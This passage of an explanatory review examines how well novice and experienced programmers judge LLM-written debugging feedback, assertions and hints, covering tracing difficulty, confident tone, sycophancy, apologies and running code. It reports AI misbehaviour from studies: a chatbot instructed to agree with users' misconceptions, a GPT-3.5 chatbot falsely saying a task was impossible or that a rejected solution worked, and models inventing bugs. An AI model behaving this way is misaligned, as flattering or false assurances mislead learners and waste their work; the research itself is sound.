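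In the questionnaire, the student volunteers judged whether the feedback was correct. ChatGPT users are not normally asked to do this, and being asked may by itself have made the volunteers check more carefully than they would at home.

### Programmers judging assertions

Kaufman and Murali (2026) describe a much larger experiment with a similar design in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. The 86 participants, Python programmers with an average age of 27, judged assertions instead of debugging feedback. Two thirds were professional developers, so most were not novices.

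An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true when the program reaches it. If the statement is false, the program stops with an error. Programmers often use assertions to check the result of a function. Take a function that should return the largest number in a list, and call its answer `result`. An LLM might offer this check:

```python
assert all(n < result for n in numbers)
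```

The assertion requires every number in the list to be smaller than the result. This is wrong, though it sounds like a definition of the largest number, because the largest number is itself in the list. For a list of 3 and 7, the correct result is 7, and the assertion fails when it compares 7 with 7. The symbol should be `<=`, "less than or equal to".

The experiment used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by an older OpenAI model. Each participant judged ten examples. In each, they saw a function, a description of what it should do and one of its assertions, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. They were told to assume that the function worked, which gave them a reliable reference that a novice with a broken program does not have.

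Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones (p < 0.001). The researchers had designed the experiment to test the effect of explanations and noticed this difference only during the analysis.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether they had judged it rightly or wrongly.

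Response times suggest one reason for the gap. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97 seconds. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). An incorrect assertion can look fine until the reader thinks of an input that breaks it, so someone who stops early will probably accept it. Kaufman and Murali also suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not include assertions that people believed a human had written.

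Accuracy varied widely around these averages from one function to another. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion but only 10% caught the incorrect one, which mishandled repeated elements. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one. Only a dozen or so people judged each assertion, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, testing only the first function would have made programmers look extremely gullible, and testing only the second would have made them look far too suspicious. The Barcelona study used one notebook for each situation, so its results could be misleading in the same way.

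### Explanations did not help

Most of the assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining what the assertion checked. Some comments were exact, while others overstated how strict the assertion was, left out part of what it checked, or did both. Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help people judge the assertions. They found no significant improvement over having no comment, even when the comment was exact.

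Incomplete comments seemed to make participants less accurate. Participants who saw them were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment, though this difference is only suggestive. Accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037), but the researchers did not adjust this result for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be due to chance. Incomplete comments had a clearer effect on confidence, which participants rated at 4.25 with an incomplete comment and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005).

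This is relevant to debugging feedback because that feedback is also an explanation. However, the comments in the assertion experiment explained an assertion that participants could read for themselves. A comment about a bug is a claim about the student's own program, and it may direct the student to the right line, a kind of help the experiment did not test.

In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. They did best when they could compare each part of the assertion directly with the description of the function. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an assertion is hard, in which case the difficulty, rather than the intuition, would explain the higher error rate.

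Neither general programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that novices would do worse than these programmers. However, most participants had programmed for at least a year, so the study provides little evidence about people in their first months.

### Students judging other kinds of AI help

Several recent studies of students address a question similar to the Barcelona one. In the largest, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave deliberately broken AI code to 917 students in a first programming course in Auckland. The students described a program in words, and an LLM wrote it. If the code passed the tests, a second step replaced it with a version that contained a small bug. But the students had a warning that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could run the code against hidden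 tests that showed it failing. Almost all the code was faulty, so students had very little correct code to tell it apart from, and the study instead measures how they repair AI code once they know it is wrong.

Without such help, students may judge AI-written code too favorably. According to *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), students in a first programming course often misunderstood LLM-written code, partly because they overestimated how correct it was.

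Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, studied debugging hints that GPT-4 wrote for students' own programs. The students were taking an introduction to data science in an online Master's degree, so they were probably older than most novices. In total, 34 students rated 139 of the hints as helpful or unhelpful. Two experienced Python teachers later rated the same hints, calling a hint high-quality if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and did not give away too much of the answer.

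Students found 68 of the 105 high-quality hints helpful (65%) and 11 of the 34 low-quality ones (32%), so they could tell the two groups apart to some extent. But they were judging whether hints were helpful, not whether they were correct. A student could find a correct hint unhelpful because it was too vague or didn't address what they were stuck on, and the researchers found many such cases. Most of the 11 low-quality hints that students found helpful were partly incorrect, and the students may have used the correct part to fix their bug. Some low-quality hints may have been entirely correct but given away too much.

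*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Florida in which 432 undergraduates from computing-related courses predicted the output of 14 short Python programs. For each program, a chatbot recommended an answer and gave reasons. Eight recommendations were right and six were deliberately wrong. The researchers counted a recommendation as accepted if the student's final answer matched it.

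Students followed 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2% of the right ones. Overall, they responded appropriately 61.8% of the time. Following every recommendation would have been appropriate 57.1% of the time, so students' own judgement improved the result by less than five percentage points.

These figures measure whether students relied on the chatbot's advice, not whether they believed it. Some students may have reached the right answers on their own, which the study would still count as accepting the advice. The study had no group without the chatbot, so it is unclear how many of the problems students could have solved alone.

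It is also unclear whether better programmers resist bad advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier pilot with 50 students, in which those who rated their programming knowledge more highly relied on the chatbot more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37). In the experiment with 432 students, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04). The larger sample deserves more weight, but both studies asked students to rate their own knowledge, which beginners don't always do accurately.

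The same signal detection calculation works for all four studies that included both right and wrong items. In the last column, 0 means students leaned neither way, and a negative number means they leaned towards accepting items as right.

| Study | What counts as accepting | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez | Calling debugging feedback correct | 76% | 47% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
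| Kaufman and Murali | Calling an assertion correct | 74% | 51% | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Phung and colleagues | Calling a debugging hint helpful | 65% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pitts and colleagues | Giving the chatbot's answer | 98% | 86% | 0.9 | −1.5 |

The d′ values are surprisingly similar, though probably partly by luck. The tasks differ, the researchers chose how difficult the wrong items were, and d′ becomes unreliable when people accept nearly everything, as they did in Florida. None of the values is high. For reference, someone with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting feedback would judge 84% of items correctly.

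How readily people accept answers varies much more. When researchers asked people whether something was correct, they accepted about half of the wrong items. When students had to answer a programming question with the chatbot's answer already on the screen, they accepted 86% of the wrong answers. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the task caused this difference. But a student who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with their code is trying to get a program to work, and hasn't been asked to judge the feedback. They may well behave more like the students in the Florida study than the participants in the Barcelona one. If so, the 47% from the notebooks would underestimate how often novices act on wrong feedback.

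## How the simplicity of the code and the feedback affects accuracy

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez concluded that students struggled to judge ChatGPT's feedback unless both the feedback and the code were simple. Their evidence is Palindromes A, the notebook that all 11 students got right, which contained a very simple program with a single fault. The conclusion may well be true, but four notebooks are too few to establish it.

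### What else set the simple notebook apart

Palindromes A was the only notebook with a very simple program. It was apparently also the only one whose program had exactly one fault, and the only one whose feedback was completely right. Any of these could have helped students judge the feedback correctly. When a program has one fault and the feedback names it, a student who confirms that fault has nothing left to check. And because the feedback was right, even a student who accepted it without reading the code would have judged it correctly.

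On the other three notebooks, students accepted the feedback in 14 of 29 answers. At that rate, 11 acceptances in a row would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries, so a habit of saying yes does not explain the result for Palindromes A by itself. Something about that notebook made its feedback convincing, but the data can't show what it was.

The study did not include a false comment on a very simple program. Catching one would have been evidence that simplicity helps students judge comments, but if students had believed it, simplicity might just make any comment more convincing.

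The study has two smaller problems. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez call the program very simple but give no measure of simplicity, so another team could not apply the same standard. They also took all four notebooks from the palindrome and run-length exercises, which left out the two exam problems they considered hardest.

### A design that could separate the explanations

An experiment could use several short programs and a more complex version of each with the same bug. For example, the function that looks for the largest number but wrongly starts from 0 could appear alone or inside a longer program that first sorts the numbers into groups. For each version, the researchers would write one correct and one incorrect comment of about the same length. Every student would see each program once, with the version and comment chosen at random. To study the effect of the number of bugs, the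 researchers could add versions with two or three.

The invented figures below show why the false comments matter. As before, d′ measures how well students tell right comments from wrong ones.

| | Right comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex programs | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Simple programs, if simplicity helps students judge | 85% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Simple programs, if simplicity makes any comment convincing | 85% | 65% | 0.7 |

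Both explanations predict that students will accept a larger share of the correct comments when the program is simple. Only students' responses to wrong comments can show which explanation is better, but the Barcelona study included no wrong comments on a very simple program.

Such an experiment would need about 93 independent answers to false comments on simple programs, and as many on complex ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong acceptances from 50% to 30%. The Barcelona students gave only 19 answers to wrong feedback in total. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on debugging feedback, so the case that simplicity helps relies mostly on reasoning about what checking a comment requires and on studies of related tasks.

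### What a student has to do to check a comment

To check a comment by reading, a student traces the program, working through it by hand on an example input while keeping the current values in mind. They then compare the outcome with the comment. How hard this is depends on how the program is written. Both functions below correctly add up a list of numbers.

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
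    for n in numbers:
        result += n
    return result
```

```python
def total(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0
    return numbers[0] + total(numbers[1:])
```

Suppose ChatGPT makes the same false comment about each: "The 0 wipes out your total, so the function returns 0."

In the loop version, the student has one changing value to follow. For the list 4, 2, 5, `result` starts at 0 and becomes 4, then 6, then 11. The line that sets it to 0 runs only once, before the loop, so it doesn't erase the total. Most students who trace the loop would probably notice this after a pass or two.

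The recursive version adds the first number to the total of the remaining numbers (`numbers[1:]` in Python), which it gets by calling itself. Each call can finish only after the next one has finished.

| Call | What it has to work out | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `total([4, 2, 5])` | 4 + `total([2, 5])` | 11 |
| `total([2, 5])` | 2 + `total([5])` | 7 |
| `total([5])` | 5 + `total([])` | 5 |
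| `total([])` | nothing | 0 |

A student tracing this down the table reaches the last row, where the function does return 0, so the false comment looks right. To reject it, the student has to know that the 0 goes back only to the previous call. They then have to work back up through the calls, remembering each call's number, to get 5, 7 and finally 11. A student who thinks the first `return` ends everything will stop at the last row and agree with ChatGPT.

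That misunderstanding is familiar, since many beginners think of recursion as a kind of loop. In a paper for the 2000 PPIG workshop on the psychology of programming, George studied novices who had learned to see recursion as a series of separate copies of the function, and who had shown this understanding by drawing diagrams. Many of them still failed to evaluate recursive functions without diagrams.

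Eye movements give some idea of which parts of a program take effort to read. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (da Costa and da Costa, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 Brazilian undergraduates predicted the output of six programs, each four to eight lines long. The students were at different stages of their degrees, so some had more experience than a novice. They looked back 50% more often when reading recursive code than when reading an ordinary `for` loop, mostly moving between the line that stops the recursion and the line that makes the next call. With `while` loops, where the program has to update its own counter, they looked back at the loop 114% more often than with `for` loops, mainly around the counter. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

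The clearest result was that students spent 62.5% longer on list comprehensions, which build a list in one line of Python, than on the equivalent `for` loops. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of simplicity.

Memory may limit tracing too. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, tested online crowd workers who knew basic Python, with 15 people in each experiment and no notes allowed. People who only had to memorise variables could recall about seven with their values. In another experiment, people worked through a program one line at a time, without being able to look back, until they made a mistake, on average at about the eighth line. Mixing up the values of two variables would explain 53 of their 101 mistakes.

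Beginners' programs seldom have seven variables, so readers probably don't usually run out of working memory. They seem more likely to mix up values. In Crichton and colleagues' experiments, each variable kept its first value. A loop keeps replacing a variable's value, which gives the reader more values to confuse, though the experiments did not test this.

### Unfamiliar code and assumed correctness

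The study closest to the design above is *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*. It tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed exactly one programming course. They read functions written by Code Llama, an older LLM from Meta. The researchers chose five problems and, for each, eight functions that covered every combination of correct or faulty, complex or not, and with or without comments. However, the students predicted what the functions would return and did not judge any feedback.

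Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. They first read a description of what a function should do and wrote the output it ought to give for three inputs. Then they read the function's code and wrote what it would return for the same inputs. Students got all three outputs right from the description in 59% of tasks, but from the code in only 32.5%. Even when they had understood the description, they predicted the code's outputs correctly only 42% of the time.

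Students did significantly better on correct functions than on faulty ones. Part of that difference may come from the study's design. When a function is correct, the right answers are the ones the student has just worked out from the description, so the student can earn full marks by copying them without reading the code, which doesn't work for a faulty function.

Many students seem to have done something like this. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. The researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, and only three students said afterwards that they had assumed it worked. A student with this habit would struggle to notice when an LLM wrongly calls a program correct, because they would judge the program by what it is supposed to do. The habit could well be stronger with students' own code,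 because they know what they meant each line to do.

Half of the students (16) described cases where they thought a function was faulty but could not work out what it would return. Ten of them could point to the place where the code did not match the description, while the other six knew only that there was a bug somewhere. A student who knows only that much might be ready to believe any bug report, true or false.

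The study found no significant effect of complexity. This is weak evidence against the Barcelona claim, because with about 80 tasks in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more. Its definition of complexity was also rough. A function counted as complex if it used repetition (a loop, list comprehension or recursion), yet one of the published examples of a non-complex function contains a `for` loop.

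Students mostly complained that the code was unfamiliar. Eighteen did not know some of the Python features, 13 had trouble with library functions, and 14 commented on the style. One had never seen two colons used as in `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Another thought a function that called itself was a mistake and answered that it would produce only errors.

Whether code is simple depends partly on who is reading it. If ChatGPT falsely says that `word[::-1]` drops the last letter, a student who has never seen this short expression can't tell from reading it that the comment is wrong. Corrected code from an LLM may be hard to judge for the same reason, since Code Llama's functions were typically written in a compact style that experienced Python programmers use but first courses often skip.

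### Bugs in simple, familiar code

Students also miss bugs in code that is short and familiar. MacNeil and colleagues showed 964 first-year students functions that each used a single loop to go through a list of numbers, for instance to find the largest or to average the negative ones. The course had already covered such loops and lists, and the instructions said that the code might contain errors. Students still found only about a third of the planted bugs, with rates ranging from 28% to 46% across the nine faulty versions.

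Students scored 92.8% on the correct functions, but roughly three quarters of the answers counted as right were blank. Excluding blanks, students were right about 76% of the time.

Some students proposed fixes that would have introduced new errors. One wanted a loop to start at position 1 instead of 0, but positions in C start at 0, so the function would have skipped the first item. A student who comes up with that diagnosis alone would presumably accept it from ChatGPT.

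Finding a third of the bugs is much worse than the 11 out of 11 on Palindromes A. The two groups differed in their courses, languages and programs, but the gap is consistent with the idea that a correct diagnosis makes a bug much easier to see. Neither study tested false diagnoses on code this simple.

MacNeil and colleagues gave the same functions to GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3 named 87.3% of the planted bugs and GPT-4 named 99.2%, far more than the students. On the correct functions, GPT-3 was right about 79% of the time and GPT-4 only about 21% (the study's text gives 42.2% for GPT-4, which does not match its table). For two of the three correct functions, all 30 of GPT-4's answers reported problems. Both models are now obsolete, and current ones raise far fewer false alarms.

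Long feedback can be hard to judge correctly because a student has to assess each item separately. For a correct function that counted zeros, GPT-4 listed six "bugs", such as missing comments and an inconsistent name. Most were style suggestions, but two described problems that unusual inputs could cause. If a student judges each item correctly 80% of the time, and the items are independent, they will judge all six correctly only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

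### Longer messages and worse results

The best evidence on feedback length comes from *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), a study of an online introductory web development course at Aalto University. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the course used three OpenAI models in turn: o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5. After an incorrect submission, students could receive either a hint about a single issue or a broader diagnosis with less guidance towards the solution. The analysis of length covered 4,437 failed first attempts for which students had received one of these messages.

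Students did worse after longer messages. For every extra 205 characters (about 35 words), the odds that the next submission was correct fell by roughly half. If 60% of students succeeded after a message of average length, for example, about 42% would succeed after one that was 205 characters longer. After the longer message, students would also take about 25% more time to submit again, and those who eventually solved the exercise would need about 21% more attempts from that point.

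Difficult wording seemed to matter less. The researchers scored each message with a standard formula based on sentence and word length, and found no clear relationship between that score and correctness. But the formula does not measure how hard a message's ideas are, and a sentence about recursion can consist entirely of short words.

Broader diagnoses were associated with fewer remaining attempts than single-issue hints of the same length and reading difficulty in all three periods of the study.

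These results don't show that longer feedback caused the worse outcomes. A badly broken program gives an LLM more to write about and also takes more work to fix. The analysis adjusted for differences between students and between exercises, but not for the number of faults in each submission. The study also didn't record whether the messages were right or whether students read them. Longer messages may have contained more false statements, or students may have lost track of the important part. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that students judge long feedback less accurately.

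A randomised experiment found no clear evidence that concise explanations help people repair code. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 online participants with Python experience one broken program each to repair. Each participant saw Python's own error message, a concise explanation by an LLM, or a longer one that added context and reasoning. Participants rated the concise explanation as clearer and less demanding. However, neither explanation led to significantly more repairs, fewer attempts or faster repairs than Python's message. With about 34 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Participants were not asked to judge whether an explanation was correct.

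Feedback can also be too short to check. A student can test "your loop never reaches the last character" by tracing a short input, so it is probably easier to judge than "your loop is wrong", which is shorter but gives the student nothing specific to test.

### When the LLM and the student both struggle

Harder problems can make the LLM less accurate as well. In the Barcelona study, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were less accurate on the two problems the researchers considered hardest, largely because it rejected correct programs. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a course in OCaml, a language in which recursion is routine. On programming problems, the models did only slightly worse on the advanced tasks, but when they had to generate explanations, most reached the study's "mastery" level about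 half as often on advanced questions as on basic ones. These models are well behind current ones.

If students also find it harder to judge comments on difficult programs, the two problems multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an LLM's comments are wrong on simple programs and 20% on hard ones, and that students accept 40% of the wrong comments on simple programs and 60% on hard ones. Per 100 comments on each kind of program, students would accept 2 wrong comments on simple programs and 12 on hard ones, which is six times as many, although the LLM made only four times as many mistakes. No study has measured both rates on the same set of programs.

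The overlap may be smaller than this suggests, because LLMs and students do not always find the same things hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models tend to agree on how difficult a question is, but their estimates differ systematically from students' actual experience. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found only a weak link between the models' failures and the complexity of the solution, though it examined programs that LLMs wrote, not feedback.

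Some of those failures came from misreading the task. In one case, every model treated an unusual problem as the standard exercise of checking whether brackets match. A similar misreading could produce a false bug report on a very simple program. The student may have an advantage here, since someone who has read the exercise carefully can notice, without tracing any code, that ChatGPT is solving a different problem.

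## The cues students use, and which of them work

Students who cannot tell from the code whether a comment is right must rely on other cues, such as how the comment sounds or what happens when they follow it. Such a cue helps only if right comments have it more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 80% of an LLM's comments are right, and 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones sound confident. A confident comment then has an 81% chance of being right, only slightly higher than the 80% for all comments.

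Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez ended each Barcelona notebook by asking students what had led them to their verdict. They summarise the answers in one paragraph without counts, so readers can't tell how common each reason was or how often it misled students. They printed sample answers under the question, such as "the words used by ChatGPT gave me confidence". Several of the students' reasons resemble these samples, so the samples may have prompted them.

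### Feedback that sounds right

Wrong feedback seemed "perfect" to some Barcelona students. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez suspect that these students treated ChatGPT as an authority, but they do not explain in their summary what made the feedback convincing.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of its answers. They also had 12 people compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Eleven were students, but all 12 had programmed for at least three years, so they were not novices.

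The participants could search the web and run code, and all of them ran some. They still failed to spot the wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of them put this down to ChatGPT's comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions and its logical, insightful explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between knowing the topic and catching the errors. (With 12 people, it could easily have missed one.)

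Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That share is high partly because of the questions the researchers picked. ChatGPT answered five of the eight incorrectly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong.

The 52% error rate is out of date, but the problem with style remains. Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT used more confident language, such as "this will certainly fix it", and warned less about risks. About 85% of its answers had a positive tone. If roughly half of these answers were wrong, as in the smaller sample, at least seven in ten of the wrong ones also had a positive tone, so tone was at best a weak guide to whether an answer was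 correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in an LLM's answer changed with how certain its explanation sounded. The researchers then simulated a system that chose the wording to match the model's confidence. A hedged answer from such a system would be a useful warning if the model was less confident when it was wrong. Students using an ordinary chatbot can't be sure that its wording reflects the model's confidence.

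### Clear descriptions and confusing wording

The Barcelona students liked descriptive feedback. Some also distrusted feedback from the start because it was confusing, and preferred to look for the errors themselves. Consider two comments on the run-length program, which never writes the last run:

- "The accumulator is flushed only on a transition, so the terminal run is never emitted."
- "Your counter starts at 1, so it counts the first character twice."

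The first is right and the second is wrong. A student who goes by clarity will misjudge both.

Whether wording is confusing also depends on the reader. In *That's Not the Feedback I Need!* (2025), a study of an AI programming tutor, 61% of the AI feedback given to experienced students was helpful, compared with 43% for inexperienced ones. Five students found the tutor's vocabulary too complex at times. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because inexperienced students also tended to ask for AI feedback without first reading the compiler's error message. But if beginners reject whatever they can't follow, they will miss some correct feedback that a more experienced student could use.

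One advantage of a clear description is that the student can compare it with the code. The comment about the counter is specific enough that a student who traces the loop will find that it is false. One sample answer in the Barcelona questionnaire described noticing that ChatGPT had misreported what the code did. That is a good reason to reject feedback, but the student has to make the comparison to find it.

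Even people with more experience sometimes skip this step. Four of the scientists interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) used an LLM's own explanations to verify the code it had written. A participant in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) chose a piece of AI-written code partly because of a comment at the top that wrongly described it as settling ties alphabetically. The physics students in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* most often inspected AI-written code by checking whether it "looked right", which for several meant glancing over it for the elements they expected.

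An explanation can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate, as happened with the incomplete comments in the assertion experiment.

### Feedback without code

Some Barcelona students distrusted the feedback because it contained no code. The missing code had nothing to do with whether the diagnosis was right, because the researchers had left it out deliberately. They wanted the feedback to guide students towards a solution without giving it to them, so they had GPT-4 Turbo put its corrected program in a separate section that they could remove.

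Including the corrected programs might not have helped students judge the explanations. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected programs nearly always passed the tests, even though its explanations often described bugs that didn't exist. *RepoDebug* (2025), which evaluated how well LLMs debug larger collections of code, similarly found that the models were generally better at producing a plausible fix than at locating the error. They also tended to report more errors than there were.

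Corrected code could be especially misleading when the original program already works, as it did in the notebook where six of ten students believed ChatGPT's claims about bugs that didn't exist. The "corrected" program would probably work too, so a student who ran only that version would see the right output and conclude that ChatGPT had fixed something.

### Agreement with what the student already believes

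Students often have a theory about their bug before they ask ChatGPT. If ChatGPT confirms it, that feels like a second opinion, but the more readily ChatGPT would confirm a wrong theory, the less reason students have to trust its agreement.

If a student's theories are right 40% of the time, an LLM that confirms 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones is very useful, because a theory it confirms has an 86% chance of being right. If the LLM tends to agree, and confirms 95% of the right theories and 70% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to just under half.

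Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to improve two model-training programs, each with four planted errors. For one program, students used a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to go along with the user's beliefs. For the other, they used one without that instruction, which usually corrected mistaken beliefs.

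With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement. With the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They spent about 47% of their working time with the agreeable chatbot acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed a misconception, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student followed irrelevant code through several rounds of errors and explained afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other.

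The experiment probably shows a larger difference between the chatbots than students would see in everyday use. The agreeable chatbot was designed to be sycophantic, and the corrective one had help from a system with access to the planted errors. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories. In pilot tests, the two chatbots had behaved alike in response to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", which gave them little to agree with. A student who asks ChatGPT an open question may therefore get a more independent answer than one who asks, "Is it because my counter starts at 1?"

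Disagreement with a chatbot can also mislead students. One participant was sure that a model with only six input features could not be overfitting (fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The corrective chatbot rightly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later rated its reliability low because they still thought it was wrong.

A correct hint can miss the problem the student is trying to solve. Phung and colleagues examined the 37 debugging hints that experts rated as high-quality but students found unhelpful. Eight of them did not address the student's concern. For instance, one student was trying to work out how to combine several spreadsheets, but the hint was about whether the file path was right. The students may well have accepted that these eight hints were correct.

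An LLM can also follow a student's diagnosis that it would label wrong if asked to check it. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models faulty Python programs with a confident but wrong diagnosis. When asked only whether the diagnosis was right, the models overwhelmingly labelled it wrong. When told to repair the program using that diagnosis, they tended to follow it, and produced fewer working programs than with a correct diagnosis. Three of the models did even worse than with no diagnosis. The models included GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the newest, and they ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Still, if a student tells an LLM to "fix the counter" and gets new code back, that doesn't confirm that the counter was the problem.

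Agreement has another cost, in that some learners check an answer only when it conflicts with what they already know.

### Apologies and repeated fixes

A chatbot's record in a conversation should be a good cue, since a student who has watched five fixes fail has reason to doubt the sixth. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) observed students in this situation by giving 37 first-semester course students at the University of Hamburg an exercise that GPT-3.5 mostly failed and access to a GPT-3.5 chatbot.

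The exercise was in Java, where a variable can hold `null`, meaning it refers to no object. A program that tries to use `null` as an object will crash. The students received a class called `Dog` in which one method did not guard against this, and they had to write code that triggered the crash. The obvious approach of passing in `null` wherever possible did not work, so they had to trace how the `Dog` object's state changed. Their next task, adding the missing check, was easier. A test runner checked every submission immediately.

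Twenty-three students used the chatbot. Only 8.8% of the 80 solutions it generated for the first part were correct. The most common request was to fix a solution that had failed, and two students each sent 13 of these. Many students repeatedly submitted the generated code, copied the error message back to the chatbot and submitted the next version. Of the submissions that followed an exchange with the chatbot, 54% were generated code with no meaningful changes. Students asked for an explanation in only 12 of the 177 messages, and only two of those were about a generated answer that had turned out to be wrong.

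Rahe and Maalej conclude that these students could not recognise when the chatbot was unable to help. The students may instead have had doubts but found it easier to ask again than to trace the code. If every attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of being right, a student would need about eight attempts for an even chance of success. Asking again could therefore have worked, though attempts in the same conversation may well repeat the same mistake.

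In 10 of the sessions, the chatbot apologised for its mistakes before trying again, and it occasionally explained them. Rahe and Maalej suspect that this increased students' trust, though they did not measure it. They cite earlier research in which people trusted a faulty automated system more after learning why it might make errors. The apologies did not make the next solution likely to work.

One chatbot conversation contained 14 apologies, the most of any, even though the chatbot had found the right solution early on. The test runner rejected that solution because its first line included the word `static`, which the students had not yet learned. The student passed on the error message, and the chatbot removed the word. But the student then copied only the body of the new version, leaving the old first line in place, and repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there. The student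 submitted a correct answer nine minutes after first receiving one.

After several failures, the chatbot falsely told another student that the code in the exercise had no fault, so the task was impossible. The student gave up, believing the researchers had tricked them. This happened to only one student, but the chatbot told another that a solution would work even though the test runner had already rejected it.

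GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and current models might solve this exercise on the first try. The experiment is still useful evidence of what students do when an LLM keeps failing, whatever the task. It recorded what students did with the generated code, but not whether they believed the explanations.

### Running the code

Many of the Barcelona students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code after following it. Running the code is the most promising cue on the list because the result depends on the program, not on how the feedback sounds. But Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez do not report how many students ran the code and still misjudged the feedback.

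Running code can also miss errors if people do it carelessly. Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 17 programmers, mostly students, five incorrect AI-written programs for finding the most common pair of letters in a text. If two pairs tied, the program was supposed to choose the one that came first alphabetically. Eight participants used an editor that automatically displayed the values of variables as the code ran, and none of them accepted a wrong program. Three of the nine who had to run the code themselves accepted one. Of those three, one had run nothing, and the other two had tried a single program on the input provided and overlooked the tie. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

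Scientists who program often do little more than run AI-written code to see whether it produces errors. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% described doing this, while only 3% mentioned a set of tests. The faulty run-length program would pass such a check, because it runs without errors but returns the wrong answer.

Novices can do well when a reliable test shows them a specific failure. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs in AI-written code in the Auckland course. Students whose first response to a planted bug was to edit the code got it working 92% of the time without asking the LLM again. The typical edit changed four characters. However, the rest of the code was correct, and no false explanation distracted them.

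### Checking a comment step by step

A student without ready-made tests can still check a comment by running the program. The comment about the counter shows how:

1. Turn the comment into a prediction. If the program counts the first character twice, it should report one A too many.
2. Choose a short input for which the prediction differs from the right answer, such as AAABB.
3. Before running anything, write down the output that the exercise requires, A3B2, and the output that the comment predicts, A4B2.
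4. Run the original program.
5. Compare the results. The program returns A3, so it counted the As correctly and the comment is false.

The student can check the suggested fix the same way. If starting the counter at 0 solves the problem, AAABB should give A3B2, but it gives A2. The last run is still missing, and the count of As, which was right before, is now wrong.

Writing down the expected output first makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. Checking the diagnosis separately from the fix also helps, because one can be right when the other is wrong.

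Whether the check works can depend on which input the student tries. Suppose the student is choosing between three comments, including the false claim that the loop stops before the last character.

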